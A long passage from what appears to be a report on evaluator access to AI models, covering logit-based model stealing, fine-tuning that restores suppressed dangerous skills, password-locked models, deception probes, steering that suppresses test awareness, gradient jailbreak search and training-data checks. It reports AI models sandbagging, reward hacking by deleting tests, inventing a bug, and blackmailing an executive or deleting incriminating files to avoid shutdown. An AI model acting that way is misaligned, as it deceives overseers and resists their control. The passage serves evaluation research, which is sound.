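Another method uses only text. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a much longer one and 10% of those an extreme one, the extreme answer has a probability of one in a thousand. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On those two models, however, Eshra and colleagues measured only over-long answers to synthetic prompts, and they warn against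 reading the results as rates in deployment. The behaviour must also come in degrees, as length does, and it is less obvious how to grade steps towards sabotage or a working weapon design.

### How logits reveal the final layer

The final layer multiplies the hidden state, a list of numbers, by a large matrix of weights to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The length of the hidden state, called the model's hidden width, is much smaller than the vocabulary, so the logits reveal information about the model.

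In a model with a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, each token has a row of two weights. Its logit is the first weight times the first hidden number, plus the second weight times the second hidden number.

| Token | Weights | Prompt 1, hidden state (3, 1) | Prompt 2, hidden state (1, 2) | Prompt 3, hidden state (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
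| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The logits for prompt 3 are those for prompt 1 plus twice those for prompt 2. The logits for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two columns, however large the vocabulary. An outsider who sees only the logits can therefore count the independent columns and learn that the width is 2. The outsider can also recover the weights from the columns, up to a transformation. Doubling the first weight in every row and halving the first number in every hidden state would leave the logits unchanged, so the outsider can't tell which version the developer has.

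In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used logits to find the widths of commercial models. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also offered a "logit bias", which let users add a number to any token's logit. By raising four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, the researchers could rebuild the full set of logits, up to a constant, for each prompt. They had OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI confirmed the widths they found.

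| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues withheld the last two widths at OpenAI's request. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

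The leak reveals only a small part of the model. In the open model LLaMA 7B, with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the final layer holds about 131 million of roughly 7 billion weights, or 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last one, but they worried that later attacks might recover more. The width also gives a rough indication of a model's total size, which developers often keep secret. Probabilities can expose hidden prompts as well. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) used them to reconstruct such prompts, in one case raising the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60%.

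OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to work by Carlini and colleagues. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 most commercial providers showed only the log-probability of the generated token and no longer offered logit bias. Ellis, Wang and colleagues could still estimate the width of 32 open models, with an average error of 23%, by sampling until the same tokens had appeared after many different prompts. For models with billions of weights, this took more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at $1 per million tokens.

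The restrictions also make evaluators' work harder. OpenAI used to return log-probabilities for text that a user submitted, which evaluators need to score a rare output, but it has withdrawn that option. Finlayson and colleagues note that logits can also help outsiders detect certain updates to a model and identify which model produced an output. An evaluator could use this to check that the provider had not changed the model during a test.

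### Distillation

Distillation is a larger commercial worry because it gives a competitor a usable model. The competitor sends the developer's model many prompts and trains its own model, the student, to imitate the replies. It can train the student on the text alone or on the token probabilities, which also show how likely the alternatives to each token were.

In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how well a model's abilities can be copied from its logits and from the text it writes. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to pass this gain on to "student" models, which started as copies of the original model. A student trained on only the highest logits at each position in the prompts recovered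 12% of the gain, and one trained on all the logits recovered 56%. A student trained on the fine-tuned model's worked solutions recovered 96%.

If this holds for larger models, hiding logits does little to prevent distillation while the text remains available. Nie and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that models can learn reasoning from another model's written chains of thought, without its logits. Their main comparison does not measure how much logits would help a competitor who already has the text, so the extra risk from sharing logits may be small but is not necessarily zero.

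### Limits that keep most of the research value

A developer can give an evaluator useful probabilities without offering everything the 2024 attack used. Neither Miller's method nor scoring a rare output needs logit bias. But if the interface scores submitted text, removing logit bias is not enough to prevent the attack, because an evaluator could rebuild the logits by submitting every token in the vocabulary as a one-token answer.

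A cap on the number of values returned per prompt would deal with this. The attack by Carlini and colleagues needs at least as many logits per prompt as the model's width, which means thousands for a large model, while a multiple-choice question needs four or five. They saw serious drawbacks to such a cap on public interfaces, because an attacker could open many accounts, and stopping that would mean tracking all users' queries together, which would reduce privacy. These drawbacks mostly don't apply to a single government evaluator with a known account.

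A cap on total volume would block the slower attack by Ellis and colleagues with little effect on research. Scoring all 1.9 million queries that Jones and colleagues generated, at 100 tokens each, would take 190 million tokens, about a thousandth of what that attack needs.

Evaluators can also tolerate less precise numbers. Rounding log-probabilities to the nearest hundredth would change the estimated probability of a 20-token answer by about 10% at most, which hardly matters in forecasts that are often wrong by a factor of ten. It is unclear whether such fine rounding would hide the model's width, since Carlini and colleagues ran only preliminary experiments with noise. They did show that a developer can disguise the width by adding small random components to the final layer. In their example, GPT-2 Small appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768, with no significant effect on its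 predictions.

These measures do little to prevent distillation from text, which evaluators already receive through ordinary query access. The results of Nie and colleagues suggest that a developer worried about distillation has more reason to limit how many written solutions and raw chains of thought an evaluator may keep than to withhold the probabilities of a few answer options.

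## Fine-tuning access

Token probabilities show how likely the current model is to give a particular answer. An evaluator with permission to fine-tune can also see what the model does after further training. This can reveal dangerous skills that the evaluator's prompts did not bring out.

### Why a few examples can restore a skill

Training a model to refuse harmful requests often suppresses a dangerous skill without removing it, so a little further training can restore the skill. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which training on as few as 10 examples jailbroke GPT-3.5.

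The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example prompts with good answers. The loss is −ln P(answer), where P(answer) is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. Each step changes the weights slightly to make the example answers more likely. If the model can already produce good answers but has learned to refuse, a small change may be enough to make it answer, and the effect can extend to questions outside the examples. Teaching a model a skill it lacks usually takes far more data.

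### What each form of fine-tuning can test

Customers of a commercial fine-tuning service upload examples, and the company trains a private version of the model on them. The company can screen the examples for harmful content. An evaluator using the service can test what a customer could do with it, including whether the screening works. But the service is a poor way to measure the model's most dangerous abilities, because the screening should reject the training data that would bring them out.

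Unfiltered fine-tuning removes that obstacle by letting the evaluator train the model on hazardous material, such as correct answers to questions about pathogens. Charnock and colleagues argue that this gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do. The evaluator still needs good example answers, which may not exist for tasks that experts can't do themselves.

Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a model according to how software scores its attempts, so the evaluator doesn't need example answers. This suits tasks where success is easy to check, such as breaking into a test computer. With a custom loss function, the evaluator can also combine aims, for instance by training a model on a dangerous task while penalising any loss of general ability. Without that penalty, a low score on the dangerous task might only mean that the training had damaged the model.

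### Password-locked models

It is hard to know whether fine-tuning has brought out everything a model can do, because nobody knows the model's true ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding skills they had already measured. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

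The tests covered programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. When the model had to write a long answer, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on problems from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

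The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed well below their true ability, however many examples they received. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by training it on answers from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their result makes that test less conclusive.

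RL recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining code errors, but did worse in mathematics. The locked model was imitating a model so bad at mathematics that it rarely produced a correct answer for RL to reward. One of the RL methods generated 32,000 attempts, so a model with a one-in-a-million chance of success on each attempt would have only a 3% chance of succeeding even once. A model that deliberately avoided showing a skill could also leave RL with too few correct answers to reward.

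A password is a very simple way to hide a skill, and a real model might hide one less obviously. In a smaller experiment, models that had the password lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired the lock later. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test models that developers had deliberately made resistant to fine-tuning.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation techniques, again with password-locked models. Charnock and colleagues cite it as evidence that methods that use a model's internals can uncover dangerous capabilities that queries miss entirely. AISI's auditing game on sandbagging also included training-based detection methods.

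### Predicting the worst case

Che and colleagues, including researchers from AISI, asked whether attacks on a model's weights or activations could also help predict how it would respond to new prompt-based attacks. They used eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove a chosen area of knowledge, to make the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology. This gave them 65 models, counting copies saved at different points in training. They attacked each model with five methods that searched for harmful prompts and six that altered its activations or weights.

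They scored each unlearning method by how much hazardous knowledge it removed and how much general ability it cost:

score = (loss of biology accuracy − loss of general ability) ÷ (original biology accuracy − accuracy from guessing).

Representation rerouting cut biology accuracy from 70% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered general ability by about one point. Its score was therefore (44 − 1) ÷ 45, or 0.96. The table compares it with three other methods.

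| Unlearning method | Biology accuracy after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on weights or activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

Fine-tuning with no more than 128 examples and 16 training steps restored more than 30 percentage points of accuracy in every model that had kept its general ability. In tests that used only prompts, representation rerouting would have appeared to remove almost all of the knowledge. TAR resisted fine-tuning better, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently.

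The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then supplied an attack that the researchers defending the models had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate of how much a prompt attack could recover, though the estimate was often far above what the tested prompts achieved. With representation rerouting, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy to 66%, while the best prompt reached 28%. A developer whose customers can't fine-tune the model could fairly object that 66% overstates the present risk, although nobody can rule out a better prompt attack.

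The success of milder changes, such as altering activations, deleting some weights or training on general Wikipedia text, tracked the success of prompt attacks more closely. Che and colleagues also tried to predict the worst result from prompt attacks using the results of four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when they could choose only prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include attacks on weights or activations. The improvement is modest and comes from one family of small models. Many of the 65 models were copies from the same training run, so they aren't 65 independent tests.

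### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published test of this kind. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, which anyone can download and train, the researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time.

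They first used RL to reward compliance with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they then added training in web browsing and on specialist datasets. On long questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, despite training on procedures with planted errors.

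For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and held back a harder, professional set for the final test. The score on the professional set rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every version of the model failed every task unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove.

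The trained versions generally scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the company's Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that gpt-oss had not reached that level either. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets, better tools for the model or more training on biology texts might have raised the scores.

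Outsiders reviewed this work but did not repeat it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that such large experiments need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. One reviewer was METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It initially received a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a different model, o4-mini, that had been through the same kind of training. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

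METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. One recommendation was to show which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability, and OpenAI published results for a version trained only not to refuse. METR was less satisfied about the criteria for "High" capability, for which OpenAI said it had internal thresholds but did not reveal them. A review like this can find weaknesses in the design, but METR couldn't check whether a different training run would have produced a more dangerous model. A government evaluator would need fine-tuning access and enough computing power to check that.

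Since then, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) has called for testing under hostile fine-tuning before any open-weight release. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks and defences in one toolkit so researchers can compare models under the same conditions. It measures general ability as well as harmful answers, which helps show whether an attack has made a model more dangerous or just less capable.

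### Did the training uncover the skill or teach it?

When a fine-tuned model passes a test that the original failed, the training may have uncovered an existing skill or taught a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, and a prompt is not reasonable if it effectively supplies the skill. For example, a model that can translate French words only when the prompt includes a French–English dictionary doesn't have the capability to translate them. A large training set, like the dictionary, can supply a skill that the original model lacked.

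When a model improves after fine-tuning on a small training set, it is less likely that the training taught it the material. The answers to 500 four-option questions contain at most 1,000 bits of information, about as much as 125 characters of plain text. The questions might also teach the model something, but a large gain across many subjects would be hard to explain unless the model already knew most of the material.

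Evaluators also test on problems that the model didn't see in training. This rules out memorised answers, but the model may still have learned a new general method during training. When Wallace and colleagues let their model browse the web during the hacking puzzles, they blocked sites that contained solutions.

An evaluator can also test whether training taught a model a skill or revealed one it already had by giving the same training to a similar model known to lack the skill. If both improve equally, the training probably taught it. The evaluator can also train a copy of the model on unrelated or poor examples. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on the weak model's own answers, and performance still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those gains probably didn't come from good information in the examples.

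OpenAI separately tested a version trained only not to refuse, which served a similar purpose. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a browser. An evaluator with a helpful-only version of that model and good browsing tools would probably have found most of the danger without fine-tuning. This would be less likely with a model that was sandbagging or had been through unlearning.

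*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for distinguishing elicitation, where training brings out a skill the model already has, from teaching, where training adds a new one. How much the distinction matters depends on who can train the model. An attacker with open weights can use the skill in either case, so the evaluator mainly needs to know how much the training would cost. If a company keeps its model closed and offers no fine-tuning, a skill that exists only after extensive teaching poses little immediate risk. A skill the model already has but doesn't show is more worrying, because a jailbreak might bring it out or the model might use it on its own.

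### The more dangerous copy

Fine-tuning a model for dangerous capabilities can leave a more dangerous version on the developer's servers. Someone could steal it, or a malicious evaluator could use it to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues warn that the training data and any methods found for bypassing safeguards could also help attackers if they leaked. Wallace and colleagues published only a high-level account of their training and did not release the resulting models.

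The developer can keep the dangerous version on machines isolated from the systems that serve customers, and let evaluators work through an interface that never releases the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each person needs, and logs of who connected and what they did. But full logs could expose a government's confidential test questions to the developer. OpenAI has offered some outside testers "zero-data retention", which protects their prompts but leaves less evidence if someone misuses the model. As a compromise, the developer could record each person's access and each training run without storing the text of the prompts.

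Deleting the fine-tuned version and its backups after the test removes the risk of later theft, but also prevents anyone from checking the result on exactly the same model. The evaluator could keep the training data and settings to recreate it, but would then have to protect them almost as carefully as the model itself.

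## Activations and gradients

Evaluators fine-tune a model to see what it writes after its weights change. With access to activations, they can instead study what the unaltered model computes before it writes anything. This is most useful when the model's output is poor evidence, either because the model is responding to signs of a test or because it leaves much of its reasoning unwritten.

At each layer, a token's activations form a list of thousands of numbers, the activation vector h. Researchers can read it, split it into parts, change it or use gradients to find out what would change it.

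### Reading a property with a probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes h and estimates whether some property is present, such as deception in the model's answer. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

Here w is a list of the probe's own weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each weight multiplied by its matching number. If h were (2, −1), w were (1.5, 0.5) and b were −1, then w·h + b would be 1.5 and the probe would give a probability of 82%.

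To train the probe, the evaluator collects texts labelled deceptive (y = 1) or honest (y = 0), runs the model on them and records h at a chosen layer. The evaluator then fits w and b using a standard procedure that minimises the average of −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p), which is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The evaluator uses a second set of texts to choose a threshold, for example one that flags only 1% of honest texts, and a third set to measure the error rates.

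The third set should differ from the training texts in topic and style, because a probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If every deceptive example came from a prompt with an instruction to lie, the probe may have learned to detect that instruction and could miss a model that lies unprompted.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion weights, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. The middle layers gave the best results.

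Even 90% accuracy is too low for finding rare lies. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 90% of honest answers and 90% of deceptive ones, and one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 answers, it would flag 90 of the 100 deceptive ones, along with 9,990 honest ones.

### Splitting activations into features

An evaluator has to decide what to look for before training a probe. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large set of directions, d1 to dn, and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of them:

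h ≈ f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fn·dn.

Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the use of many directions at once, so most of the weights f are zero for any given token. Each direction is called a feature, and many match something a person can name.

Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the model's *System Card* (2025). The company trained an autoencoder on a middle layer and labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activated it and the output tokens it made more likely. One feature responded to false statements and invented terms, and it made words like "fake" and "fraud" more likely, so the researchers called it "fake or suspicious content".

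They then compared an early version of the model with the final one. On tests that tempt a model to misbehave, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had grown most during training. In one set of tests, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, so the change could not have come from the model's own remarks about being tested. The top ten also included features for word fragments and JavaScript code. The researchers had to pick out the features that seemed relevant, and they labeled those by hand.

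### Suppressing "this is a test"

A feature that grows during training may still have no effect on what the model does. Steering tests this by changing the activations while the model runs. To suppress a concept with direction v, the evaluator replaces h with

h − αv,

where α sets the strength. Too small an α does nothing, and too large an α makes the model write nonsense.

Anthropic suppressed 14 directions one at a time. Ten were autoencoder features, with labels such as "fictional content and entities" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

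*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses gradients to find directions for the same model. It measures how a small change in h at one layer would change the final layer's vectors, at that token and later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. Multiplying h by J, and the result by the weights that produce the logits, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that h makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

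When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one, "panic" appeared in the reading at the moment the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word to do with deception. To study the effect of test awareness, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 tokens, including "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark", while Sonnet 4.5 worked through a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down.

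| Test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mentioned being tested, normally | Misbehaved, normally | Misbehaved with test awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% for the most effective directions; mostly 0–5% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Blackmail (180 runs) | 71% | 0% | 7% (13 runs) |

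In the blackmail test, removing the directions cut explicit mentions of being tested from 71% to 3%.

To check whether any strong disturbance would make the model misbehave, Anthropic repeated the first test with ten random features at the same strength. These reduced the model's remarks about testing by less and produced no misbehaviour. The control doesn't rule out every other explanation. In one run the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning about it, which was unusual, and Anthropic thought the steering might have damaged its reasoning. The directions might also mix test awareness with something like ethical restraint, although the prompt pairs didn't refer to good or bad behaviour.

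The results still show that the normal scores overstated the model's safety, but they don't suggest that its good behaviour was all an act. It still refused on ethical grounds in most of the altered blackmail runs, and its worst result in the first test was below the roughly 11% that its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored without steering.

These percentages do not estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. Steering can put a model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces, and real situations may elicit misbehaviour more or less often than the invented ones. In a separate analysis of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, four of the features only weakly predicted which responses were misaligned, so they explain little of the ordinary variation in behaviour even though they can influence it.

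### Later models

Anthropic has repeated this kind of work on later models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests showed internal signs that the model considered it might be in a test. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion summary, reports that Anthropic used gradients to estimate how much each of that model's features contributed to the output. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the activations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

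The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are harder to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing test awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects elsewhere. The model may therefore be easier to misuse in practice than in tests, or considering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Steering also reduced the model's writing about tests more than its unspoken awareness of them.

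Researchers can check whether suppression reveals a model's real behaviour by trying it on a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Tim Hua, at the research programme MATS, describes a project that trained models to act differently when evaluated.

These methods may matter more as written reasoning becomes less reliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. The card's assessment of how far to trust the other alignment tests includes white-box analysis.

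### Searching with gradients

Steering starts from a concept that the evaluator already suspects. Gradient search starts from a bad output, such as agreement to a harmful request, and looks for inputs that make it more likely. The evaluator adds some tokens to the request and computes g, the gradient of the bad output's score with respect to the vector that represents one of those tokens. Replacing a token whose vector is e with one whose vector is e′ should change the score by about

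(e′ − e)·g.

With 20 added tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are two million possible single replacements. One backward pass through the model computes the gradients for all 20 positions, which is enough to rank every replacement. The ranking is approximate, so the evaluator then runs the model on the few hundred most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats the process. Someone limited to queries would have to try replacements without this guidance.

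This search often produces gibberish prompts that human testers miss. Evaluators can also use gradients to improve a prompt that a person wrote, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that combining methods finds vulnerabilities better than using a single one. Evaluators without gradients can still develop attacks on an open model and use them on a closed one, and several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

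Searching over text is harder because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Attacks on activations avoid this problem. The evaluator follows the gradient in small steps to find a small change δ to the activations h that makes the bad output as likely as possible when the model continues from h + δ. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures, including backdoors, are easier to find this way because the inner layers represent concepts more abstractly than words do.

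If no small δ produces the bad output, that is more reassuring than if a list of prompts fails to produce it, because δ can also reach states that nobody has found a prompt for. In image models, resistance to attacks on activations has been a good indicator of resistance to attacks on the input. The evidence is weaker for language models, although Che and colleagues found that attacks on activations somewhat helped predict whether new prompts would succeed. A successful attack on activations may also be a false alarm, because there may be no text that produces h + δ.

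### Can white-box access show that a failure is absent?

The strongest claim for white-box access is that it could provide evidence that a model lacks a particular flaw. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. With queries alone, testers can only collect answers and look for bias. But if no classifier could predict from the activations whether a user had described themselves as conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers.

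The reasoning is sound in the ideal case. Later layers can use only what earlier layers pass on, so if the activations for the two users were identical from some layer onwards, at every token the model could still use, its answers would have the same probabilities for both users.

When a probe fails to find information in a model's activations, the information might still be at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The chance-level results that Boxo and colleagues got on the smallest models therefore don't prove that those models' activations contain no trace of deception. A probe's results on the test texts also might not hold for other texts.

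The test would also rarely give the reassuring answer, because a model that can reply correctly when asked "what did I say my politics were?" must have kept that information somewhere. The evaluator then has to show that the model doesn't use it when answering other questions, which requires changing the activations. Boxo and colleagues could often remove the direction a probe had used, train another probe on what remained, and repeat this many times, finding about 20 directions for deception in one model and nearly 100 in others. So if a model behaves the same after an evaluator removes one direction, it might never have used the information, or it might still be reading it from other directions.

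A list of features doesn't solve the problem either. The autoencoder's sum only approximates h, and the model can use whatever the sum leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues' method finds only concepts that match a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. Anthropic reports that a model prevented from using these representations still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a misaligned behaviour practised often enough might also bypass these representations.

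In one experiment, they examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it began to answer an ordinary programming request, words such as "secretly" and "trick" ranked high in the readings, though nothing in the request called for deception. The readings showed no sign of deception on prompts unrelated to programming, so an auditor who checked only those prompts would have found nothing wrong with a model known to be misaligned. The researchers also knew which words to count, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not.

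Researchers have worked out in detail how some networks perform simple tasks, which could let them predict behaviour on whole classes of inputs. Casper and colleagues describe extending such work to large models as an open challenge. Until that is done, proving that a behaviour is absent remains an aim, and white-box results can support only limited claims, for example that suppressing 14 directions produced no misconduct in one set of financial-crime scenarios. Anthropic cautions that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests probably wouldn't give enough confidence about its behaviour in the real world.

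### What access each technique needs

An interface can let evaluators read chosen activations. Evaluators can do far more if it lets them run their own code on the developer's servers while the model computes.

| Technique | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| Applying a finished probe | Activations at one layer, or only the probe's score |
| Training a probe | Activations for the evaluator's own labelled texts |
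| Training a sparse autoencoder | Activations in bulk, or code that runs beside the model |
| Steering | Permission to change activations during a run |
| Searching for bad prompts | Gradients for a score that the evaluator chooses |
| Attacking activations | Gradients, and permission to change activations |
| Reading activations as words, as Gurnee and colleagues do | Gradients between layers, and the final layer's weights |

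The amount of data alone can require running code on the developer's servers. If a model's activation vectors have 8,192 numbers, each stored in two bytes, one layer produces about 16 kilobytes per token, or about 16 terabytes for a billion tokens. Training an autoencoder on the same servers as the model would avoid transferring that data.

An evaluator can use all of these techniques without a copy of the weights if the interface is flexible enough. But repeating the suppression experiments requires permission to change activations as well as read them. An evaluator who could only read them could find signs that a model recognises a test, but couldn't suppress those signs to see whether the model's behaviour changes. A government negotiating for "access to activations" would therefore need to specify both permissions.

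## Training data, data pipelines and training code

Activations and gradients can show that a model treats a scenario as fake or would respond badly to some prompt, but they seldom show where the tendency came from. The training data and code might show its source, and they can also help an evaluator check whether the developer took the safety steps it claims, which tests of the finished model can't directly establish.

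### What there is to inspect

A developer's filter code removes duplicates, junk and unwanted topics from the raw text, much of which comes from the web. The training material also includes synthetic data written by other models, and fine-tuning examples from contractors or models. For reinforcement learning, the developer builds environments, which are simulated tasks such as repairing a program, each with a grader that scores the model's attempts. The training code determines which version of each dataset the model sees, in what order and how often, and how each example changes the weights.

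| Material | What an evaluator can look for |
|---|---|
| Raw pretraining text | Dual-use material (useful for both research and weapons); sources that outsiders could tamper with |
| Filtered pretraining text | Dangerous text that got past the filters; copies of test questions; planted documents |
| Filter rules and code | Whether the claimed filter exists, and what it removes |
| Synthetic data | Which model wrote it, and with what instructions |
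| Fine-tuning examples | Behaviour the developer encouraged; examples that closely resemble known safety tests |
| Environments and graders | Ways to score well without doing the task |
| Training code and settings | Which datasets the developer actually used, and how |

Leaked test questions, which can inflate a model's score, are among the easiest problems to find in training data. Casper and colleagues note that access to the data can help evaluators avoid this contamination. AISI could have used such access to check whether Astra's training data included the mathematics problems it was tested on.

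The simplest way to check whether training data contains a test question is to search for passages that share, say, 13 consecutive words with it. A government that wants to keep its questions secret can send the developer hashes instead. A hash is a short code computed from a passage, and it is impractical to recover a long passage from its hash without already having the passage. The developer computes the same codes for its own data and reports any matches, so it learns only about passages it already holds. Rewording or translating a question changes the hash, so this check finds only exact copies.

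A grader can reward cheating without anyone intending it to. Suppose a model is trained to repair a program, and the grader runs a set of tests that the model can edit. If the model deletes the failing tests, it gets full marks, and training makes it more likely to do so again. An evaluator can read the grader's code to look for such gaps, or submit deliberately worthless answers to see whether any earn marks.

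### Checking a filter

Filtering has some of the strongest evidence of any data-related safety step. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a study by researchers from AISI and the nonprofit EleutherAI, tested whether removing text about dual-use biology from a model's training data keeps the model from learning the subject. The filter first looked for keywords that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. It could then pass any document with two or more keywords to a small classifier, which judged whether the text was really about the hazardous topics. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

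The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strict version of the filter removed every document the keyword search flagged, 8.42% of the main dataset. For the last 50 billion tokens of training, a looser version used the classifier to decide which flagged documents to remove, and kept almost half of them.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology. On hazardous-biology questions without answer options, they scored no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology for 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, which had failed within several hundred steps in earlier studies.

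When a fine-tuning test brings out no dangerous skill, the model may lack the skill or the fine-tuning may have been poor. Evidence that the developer removed the relevant text from the training data makes the first explanation more likely and the second less likely.

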